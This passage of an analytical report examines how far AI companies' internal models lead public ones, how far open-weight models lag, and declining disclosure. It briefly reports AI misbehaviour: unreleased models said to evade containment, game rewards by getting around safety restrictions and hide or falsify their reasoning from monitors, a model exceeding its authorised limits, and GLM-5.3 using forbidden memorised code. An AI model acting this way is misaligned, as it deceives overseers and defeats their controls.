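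The gap in months depends on how fast one thinks Anthropic is moving. Anthropic estimated that its scores rose by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. The 5-point gap is almost four months of progress at the slower pace and about two months at the faster one. If the faster period starts at Opus 4.6 instead, the pace is 67.4 points a year and the gap is less than one month. But that figure is based on so few models that it mostly reflects the jump to Mythos, so two months is the more sensible estimate.

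An average cannot show whether a gap is growing. If internal models were 8 points ahead for three months and then 3 points ahead for four months, their average lead would be just over 5 points. The average would be the same in the reverse order, but the gap would be widening instead of narrowing.

The points on the chart suggest that the gap rose and fell. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and noticed that two of the internal snapshots, from Models 2 and 3, have the same dates as public models. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks the models in each pair are different versions of one pretrained model, which would mean that Anthropic's staff and customers sometimes got closely related models on the same day. If nothing stronger was in wide use inside Anthropic on those dates, the gap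 must have been well above 5 points on other dates.

Brinton's period also begins on the day an unusually strong model became available inside the company, which probably raises the average. Seven months is too short to show whether a gap of 5 points is new, but a longer series with the same dating rule might.

The scores have two weaknesses. Anthropic supplied the scores for its unreleased models, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Infobae reports that METR itself warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. If it does, 5 points on the index would mean less in ordinary work.

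The chart also covers only Anthropic, and the gap at OpenAI or Google could be larger or smaller. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so an evaluator could in principle draw similar charts for the other three.

A difference in scores doesn't measure how much each side can do with its models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users. His figure is a loose guess, but a company that can run thousands of copies on a problem will learn things about a model that a subscriber to the same model won't.

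### Models that companies are holding back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits on what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is poor evidence about the size of the gap, because a model can overstep its limits without being much stronger than the one already released.

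Anthropic's hold on new frontier models is better confirmed, because Amodei announced it himself on 30 November. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, the company is holding them back because its safeguards are not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. The hold's scope is less clear. It applies to general release, so Anthropic can still give a new model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview. Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve, and complains that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

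The hold will widen the gap if it lasts. If Anthropic's internal models kept improving at about 29 points a year, each month without a public release would add about 2.4 points. But Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, which counteracts the widening by slowing the internal models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects in the meantime.

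Nobody outside the company can check either date because, as Tech Trenches points out, no outsider saw the original November plan or will see pretraining start. A delay in training is harder to verify than a delay in release, since the public can see that a product has not appeared.

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills reported in Axios that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Her sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that models trained by trial and error had become better at cheating for their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had monitored models by reading the reasoning they wrote out before answering, but the sources said the most advanced internal models had begun to hide that reasoning or write a misleading version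 of it. If this is right, the gap in knowledge about safety may be wider than the gap in scores, since outsiders can't look for these faults in models they can't use.

The companies confirmed parts of this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to that company's delayed pretraining. Neither statement establishes the sources' claim that the unreleased models are "far more powerful" than the released ones. The METR chart offers a partial check for Anthropic, and an average lead of 5 points is modest. But Brinton's calculation stops two months before the article appeared, so the sources may have had newer models in mind.

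Mills also cites mathematics as public evidence of what unreleased models can do. She writes that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with a research version of Claude that the company has not released, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been open for more than 150 years. She doesn't mention any check by independent mathematicians. Until experts have reviewed the proof closely, or it has been fully translated into a form a computer can check, it is only a company employee's claim, and outsiders can't use it to judge how strong the model is.

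OpenAI's mathematical results, which Mills also mentions, are easier to assess. In October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Outsiders can run those checks without access to the model, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The checked proofs set a minimum for what the model can do, but outsiders can't see its failures or how much help or computing power it needed.

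Some of Mills's sources suggest keeping the most advanced models inside the companies and offering outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. The release lag would then no longer be a useful measure, because the strongest models would never be released and outsiders would know them only by their results.

### Releases that continued

Competition was still bringing strong models to market while companies were announcing delays. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions the Mythos and Fable updates in its report on the pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article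 hostile to Amodei's proposals. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but soon had a GPT-6.2 Astra that outsiders could test.

Some of these were the strongest models outsiders had measured. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models held the top two places on Epoch AI's index in mid-November. Hong and her colleagues at Epoch AI also gave them and four other models tasks from their own work, and none of the six met the standard they expect of an employee. Outsiders could do this kind of testing only after the models were released, but they could do it within days or weeks.

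The gap can stay steady even when releases are frequent, because a company can release a model every month and still keep a better one. Model 4 was in wide use at Anthropic by late September, and Fable 5.2 came out about six weeks later, in November. If Fable 5.2 is a version of Model 4, the release lag had fallen to less than half of the wait for Mythos. dprkay guesses that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos class, based on its high score and the pace at which Anthropic trains such models, which would be consistent with Fable 5.2 being a version of it. If they are different models, Model 4 may be among those that Anthropic is now holding back. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because METR published only codenames.

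Brinton's comparison of Anthropic's internal and public models leaves out other companies' products. A customer who cannot get Anthropic's newest model can buy OpenAI's or Google's, and whenever one of those is better than Anthropic's public model, the public is closer to Anthropic's internal models than his figure suggests. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single release by a rival could erase a two-month lead inside one company. Anthropic's hold will therefore set the public back less if Google and OpenAI keep releasing models. If they adopt similar holds, as OpenAI's new safety requirements make more likely, the public will have no other seller to turn to.

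## How closely open-weight models follow, and what their weights reveal

Researchers who want to examine a model's internals, retrain it or be sure of having the same model next year depend on the best weights they can get. A company can stop selling a model, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. How much these open-weight models can teach researchers about the frontier depends partly on how far the models lag behind it, and estimates of that lag range from about two months to ten.

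### How researchers measure the lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that, since January 2023, open-weight models had on average reached each new score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) about three months after closed ones, and the best open model had trailed the leader by 7 points. Both averages are imprecise, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. The gap closed in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

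Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by four months and 8 points from January to May 2026, both slightly more than its earlier estimates. This is only weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind, because both figures are well inside the earlier intervals and Epoch AI had changed its method to average the lag over days instead of over scores.

An analysis posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 gives a less favourable picture of open models. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold on a benchmark and an open model crossing the same threshold, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The analysis covered about 110 such gaps from 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the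 nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose organisers keep the questions secret. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The writers suspect that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. Epoch AI gives a similar reason why its own estimate may be too low. But some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its models' scores. The true gap on unfamiliar problems is therefore probably longer than 4 to 6 months, but it could be shorter than 8 to 10.

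The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short hacking and security tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated computer networks to attack. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On that network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network comparison because it has only a few such networks.

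These results put open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The forum analysis found a widening gap, but both findings may be right. That analysis covers mathematics, reasoning and other subjects as well as coding, and it appears to predate GLM-5.2, which CAISI also judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data on general ability and put the gap at 4 to 8 months, narrower than two years earlier.

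### Why the figures disagree

Epoch AI's figures for the gap in months and in points don't fit the yearly trend of about 15 points, partly because the frontier rises in steps. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, so the gap was nearly 8 points, about the average for those months. At the trend rate, that is six months of progress. But closed models had passed 151.6 by 18 November 2025, only five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored well above Kimi K2.6.

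Epoch AI's allowance for ties can shorten the lag much further. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the lag starts only when stronger models arrived on 5 February 2026. That makes it eleven weeks, even though the two models and the gap in points between them are the same.

When a company releases a much stronger closed model, the gap in points widens that day by the full size of the improvement, while the gap in months grows by one day, however large the improvement. The gap in months therefore doesn't indicate how long open models will need to reach the new leader.

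The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted the lag of open-weight models on the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this projection seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 of the company's benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and had hardly changed over the whole period.

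### October to December 2026

Dborin's date has now passed. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. For each open model, he found the first day on which a closed model on public sale had reached the same score. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its main index, so he used another of its indexes, which scores old and new models on one scale.

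Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level on 1 September. The lag then grew by a day each day, so estimates that count only release days will show a shorter lag than those that average over every day, as Epoch AI's do. Five days after the weights came out, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scores 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337. The lag in days did not reflect this jump.

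Results from autumn conflict on how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of the gap, based on a version of the ECI for security tasks. The top open model on that index was GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test in which two open models matched or beat five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security, an Israeli company, planted flaws in websites built for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86 per cent.

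That is some evidence against the idea that open models do well only on familiar questions. But the test measured how well each model worked inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents, and it left out Anthropic's models. DeepSeek's model also strayed from its assigned target more often than the others, which would be a drawback for a company testing its own network.

Some observers expect the lag to grow. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and American companies had made distillation harder. This was a forecast, and Raschka's figure a week later did not show such a gap.

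| Test | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if ties don't count |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
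| Artificial Analysis's progress index | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

### Adding the release lag

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could already use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For a university group that needs weights as strong as the model Anthropic's staff are using, the wait has two parts:

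total lag ≈ open model's lag behind released models + release lag

Epoch AI's four months plus the three and a half months between wide internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5 come to about seven and a half months, or nine and a half under Epoch AI's stricter rule for catching up. If the release lag is closer to the two months implied by Brinton's average for Anthropic, the total is six months, or eight under the stricter rule.

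The sum is rough because its parts come from different scales. The first part covers all the leading companies on the ECI, while the second is either one company's wait for one model or an average on AECI. The gaps in points (8 on the ECI and 5 on AECI) can't be meaningfully added.

Actual dates give similar totals. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka found it level with Fable 5, released 175 days earlier. Most Anthropic employees had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since late February. An American laboratory that avoids Chinese models would therefore have waited about nine months for an open-weight model that strong, and one that uses them would have waited a little over eight months at most, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that level by 4 November.

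Open-weight models can catch up faster on a particular skill. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected partners. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test of exploiting flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 came out less than about six months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. In July AISI had declined to predict whether open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump in cyber ability. GLM-5.3 nearly did on this test, but Barry's broader index still put it more than half a year behind.

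### What outsiders can do with weights

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model on their own machines without the developer learning what they do with it. They can also retrain the model on new examples, inspect its internal calculations and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time. AISI lists these as benefits of open weights and says that some of its own safety research, including work by its Model Transparency team, needs them.

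Someone who has a model's weights also doesn't have to persuade anyone that a request is legitimate. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about a survey by the research firm RedMonk, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help when attackers targeted it, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company defended itself with a GLM model instead.

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 included an experiment that outsiders could not have done on a closed model. Its researchers altered a copy of the model so that it refused fewer harmful requests but still did most of its normal tasks. This suggests that developers can't rely on refusals to prevent misuse once they publish a model's weights. Anthropic sells closed models and has long argued that open ones lack safeguards, so it has an interest in this result. But other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and check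 the finding, which they can't do with most of what Anthropic reports about its own models.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3 by asking it to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source programs. Code the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way.

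This kind of familiarity could make open models look stronger on public tests than on private ones. It may not explain much of the difference, though, because Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. The experiment did not strictly require open weights, but they let another team rerun the same tests on the same model, even after the closed models of that time are no longer available.

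### What the weights leave out

A model's weights show its size and structure, but not how its developer trained it. If a model repeats a passage of code from memory, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, but the weights can't provide a list of the rest of that data or of what the developer filtered out. They also don't show which experiments failed, and knowing that would save a rival or a safety researcher a lot of effort.

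The weights also don't show how the company's staff use the model, how much of the company's research the model does, or what went wrong during development. Access to GLM-5.3's weights, for example, doesn't give outsiders this information about Zhipu.

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their own services for misuse, and they know things about it that outsiders don't. Nobody has monitoring records for the copies of an open-weight model that people run privately, so nobody can spot and stop misuse there. AISI points out that the developer can't withdraw the model either.

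An open model is also an imperfect guide to a closed one with similar scores. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful ends. Someone who studied only GLM-5.2 would learn a good deal about what a model of that strength can do but little about how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards work. They might also miss the faults that Mills's sources described in unreleased models, such as writing misleading accounts of their own reasoning, because a weaker open model may not have them.

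### Who still publishes weights

Weights already online will remain available, but new ones depend on a few companies. RedMonk found in September that 51 per cent of the 96 models it tracked were open in some form. However, @IT reports that nearly all the largest and strongest were Chinese, and that their developers had begun to attach more conditions. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 were stricter than those for Kimi K2. Alibaba published a small Qwen 3.8 model under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the largest version, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen 4, its newer large model, is available only as a paid service, according to Tom's Hardware.

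Some American companies have become more open with their weights and others less. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed. OpenAI stopped publishing weights with GPT-3, then released some again in 2025 with its gpt-oss models. Google has published no new series of its open Gemma models since April 2026. Two American newcomers partly made up for this late in 2026. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November, a small model that Artificial Analysis scores level with Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8. Amazon followed with Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model on Raschka's measure.

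Even companies that publish weights now tend to take longer to do so. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to do the same for Llama 3.1. RedMonk thinks the reasons for such delays are shifting from safety checks to commercial ones. The delays add to the lag for anyone who needs the weights, and Raschka's figures include them because he uses the day the weights became public.

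Companies have different reasons for giving models away, and some are more durable than others. Nvidia hopes its open models will help it sell more chips, and Alibaba uses its models to attract cloud customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable large business to pay for the work, although the Chinese government supports both, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips.

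American users could also lose access to Chinese models for political reasons. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face were among the companies that signed a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 had signed by the end of that week.

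If developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, the lag would grow even if closed models stopped improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind at the start of December, and if nobody releases a stronger open-weight model by June 2027, the lag will be nine months.

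## What developers publish about their models and research

Outsiders usually can't learn how a developer trained and tested its model unless the developer publishes the details, and developers used to publish more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the main sources of its training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. These examples cover only one company, but a team of academics has been trying to measure disclosure across the industry since 2023.

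### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they tell the public about their main AI model and their practices. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. A company can earn one point on each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides these into three groups. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its size, test results and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

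Two members of the team independently judged every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft score by correcting mistakes or supplying more information. These responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The team has gathered its evidence differently each year. In 2023 it used only what companies had already made public. In 2024 it asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 did. In these reports, the companies published new information on about 17 indicators each, which accounts for much of that year's improvement. In 2025 only 7 of 23 companies sent a report. The team wrote reports for another six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public documents.

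The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

### What companies keep secret

Companies revealed least about their training data. They earned 15 per cent of the available points for describing its size, languages and subject matter and for letting others inspect or recreate it. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of these points. As a group, the companies earned 25 per cent for information on how much people use their models and for what, 26 per cent for computing power, and 29 per cent for the models' users and effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most 3 of the 34 points for what went into their models. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train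 say least about it.

Trade secrets and copyright lawsuits give companies reason to keep quiet about their data. Google told the team that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals and attackers reconstruct its approach. It also said that disclosing its data sources could help people poison them by planting harmful material where a developer will collect it.

Wan and colleagues reply that companies have a choice, because IBM faces the same legal and commercial conditions and earned all 34 points. IBM disclosed that its Granite model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. But IBM risks less by disclosing, because a $10 million model is far from the frontier, where a training run costs hundreds of millions, and because IBM sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying.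 Its score shows that a company can publish these facts, although it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so without losing more than IBM did.

### How much of the decline is real

Much of the 17-point fall in the average comes from changes to the index. Stanford University (2025) attached a caveat to the figure because its team had changed the criteria. The team kept 9 indicators, added 55, and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model could do "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained the model to have. A few became easier. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

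The list of companies also changed. Four newcomers, xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 21.5 points. The average for the nine companies with scores in both years fell by only 5 to 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Two of those nine rose sharply, IBM by 31 points and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, by 16.

IBM and Writer matter less to the question of the knowledge gap, though, than the companies at the frontier. The index has scored four frontier companies in every edition.

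| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the four | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

These four lost 13.5 points on average between 2024 and 2025, more than twice as much as the nine, and ended up below their 2023 level. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average for all companies is still 4 points higher than in 2023, but that average hides the four companies' decline. Meta accounts for over half of their loss since 2024, and the stricter criteria must explain some of the rest. Anthropic's small fall may not be meaningful, because the company wrote its own report in 2024 and the Index team wrote it in 2025. Reports by the team scored about half as high as reports by companies, partly because the team can't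 include unpublished information.

The most reliable evidence of a decline is information that a company disclosed in 2024 and withheld in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had said that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads) using 6 × 10²³ calculations, but gave neither figure for its next model. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request that Llama 2 should refuse, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Mistral switched from an open-weight flagship model to a closed one. Most of these losses are small individually. They show that some companies became more secretive, but Wan and colleagues give them as examples and do not count how many disclosures went the other way.

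The more serious change may be that the share of companies willing to submit a report to the index fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent. The 2024 reports made new information public, so the index was a way of getting information as well as measuring it. With fewer companies taking part, it became much less effective at getting information.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues republished the paper in a journal in 2026, but the scores are for the models that companies regarded as their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. These models predate most of the unreleased models discussed earlier, so the scores don't measure how open the companies are now. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires companies to publish a summary of it.

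### Research papers

Academics who joined technology companies in the 2010s could usually keep publishing, and many took the jobs on that understanding. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that this was ending. The success of ChatGPT had made the research commercially valuable, and leading companies were asking staff to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

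The clearest evidence about one company's publication rules concerns Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had changed its rules to protect its teams' ability to contribute.

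A six-month embargo only delays outsiders' access to research, but the company may have moved on to another method by the time a paper appears. Outsiders may never hear about a paper that fails the review. The rule on product weaknesses matters most for safety, because those are the findings an outside evaluator would want to follow up.

Secrecy affects rivals less than academics, because rivals hire each other's employees. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff, found that 60 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. They can't take DeepMind's documents, but they keep their experience of what works. University researchers who used to learn the same things from DeepMind's papers have no such source. Zeki's staff think the stricter rules may have driven some people away, though Nolan's sources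 also mention higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public.

Data on how much developers publish is weaker than the reporting on rules. In June 2026 The Information described an investor's campaign for more open academic publishing as a reaction to frontier companies releasing less, but gave no count. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research quality, published a count in July. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that his team looked at 317 AI companies worth at least $1 billion and found that 166 had never led a published study. OpenAI was the most cited, with 39 per cent of the group's citations.

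OpenAI's citation count doesn't show that the company is open. Only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers. The count combines all years from 1998 to 2025, so old papers could account for most of the citations, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI publishes more or less than it used to. It also covers only startups, which leaves out Google and Meta, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Settling whether output has fallen would require a yearly count for each frontier company, divided by its number of researchers.

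Companies now also publish research produced by their models. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, the Fields Medal winner Hugo Duminil-Copin warned that such mass releases could disrupt research and discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). Mathematicians gained hundreds of results to check, but learned almost nothing about how OpenAI built the model that wrote them. Counting the manuscripts as research output would therefore make OpenAI misleadingly appear more open in 2026 than ever before.

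### Longer documents

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe the models' tests, risks and safeguards. These cards have grown longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 3, in March 2024, was about 40 pages, and its card for Claude 4, in May 2025, was about 120. Anthropic has also begun to publish risk reports, in which it argues from the evidence that a model is unlikely to cause a particular kind of harm. The first, in October 2025, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. The public versions can leave out material that reviewers see.

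Outsiders have used some of this information. Anthropic itself estimated that Mythos Preview was almost 6 points above the company's previous trend, and it also disclosed when its staff started using the model. Without those disclosures, nobody outside could have dated the start of the release lag. The index is another example. An earlier study of voluntary promises to the Biden administration found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights from theft. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the index had described their measures, some because the index team asked.

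Length is a poor guide to how much companies disclose, however. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had become longer since 2023, partly because companies now explained why they were not answering. Anthropic's report used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, calling the information proprietary and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged 33 times that it did not disclose something. A longer system card can also contain less detail on a particular subject. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how automated filters and human reviewers caught misuse, when the company warned or suspended users, and how it looked for new kinds of abuse. The card for o3 included little about this beyond a remark that the model could refuse to make certain images.

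Researchers can also miss relevant facts that are public. The team had an AI agent search public documents about the six companies that sent no report. On average, for each company, the agent found information the human researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. If specialists who spent weeks on the task overlooked this much, a regulator or journalist with less time will overlook more.

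A test result is most useful when others can repeat the test. The index gives a point for repeatability only if the company releases the code and the prompts.

| What the company tested | Companies that published results | Companies that published enough to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks, before release | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effect of safeguards | 3 of 13 | None |

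None of the frontier companies is in the last column. None of the 13 disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data either, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. There are good reasons to withhold some prompts. A published set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and later models might train on it. But those reasons don't apply to most coding or mathematics tests, whose results companies publish because good scores help sell the product.

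Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, but they have to trust the developer's results when those depend on an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or private test questions.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published internal pretraining metrics in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Frontier companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a common measure of progress and promise not to exceed certain values of it until they could monitor their models better.

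The measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before the company trains it to follow instructions or solve problems. The model reads a text it has never seen and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. No model can reach that, because no one can predict every word of a text, and nobody knows how low the score can go.

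GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.8 were much stronger in mathematics and cybersecurity, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more surprising abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.7, a probability of about 50 per cent.

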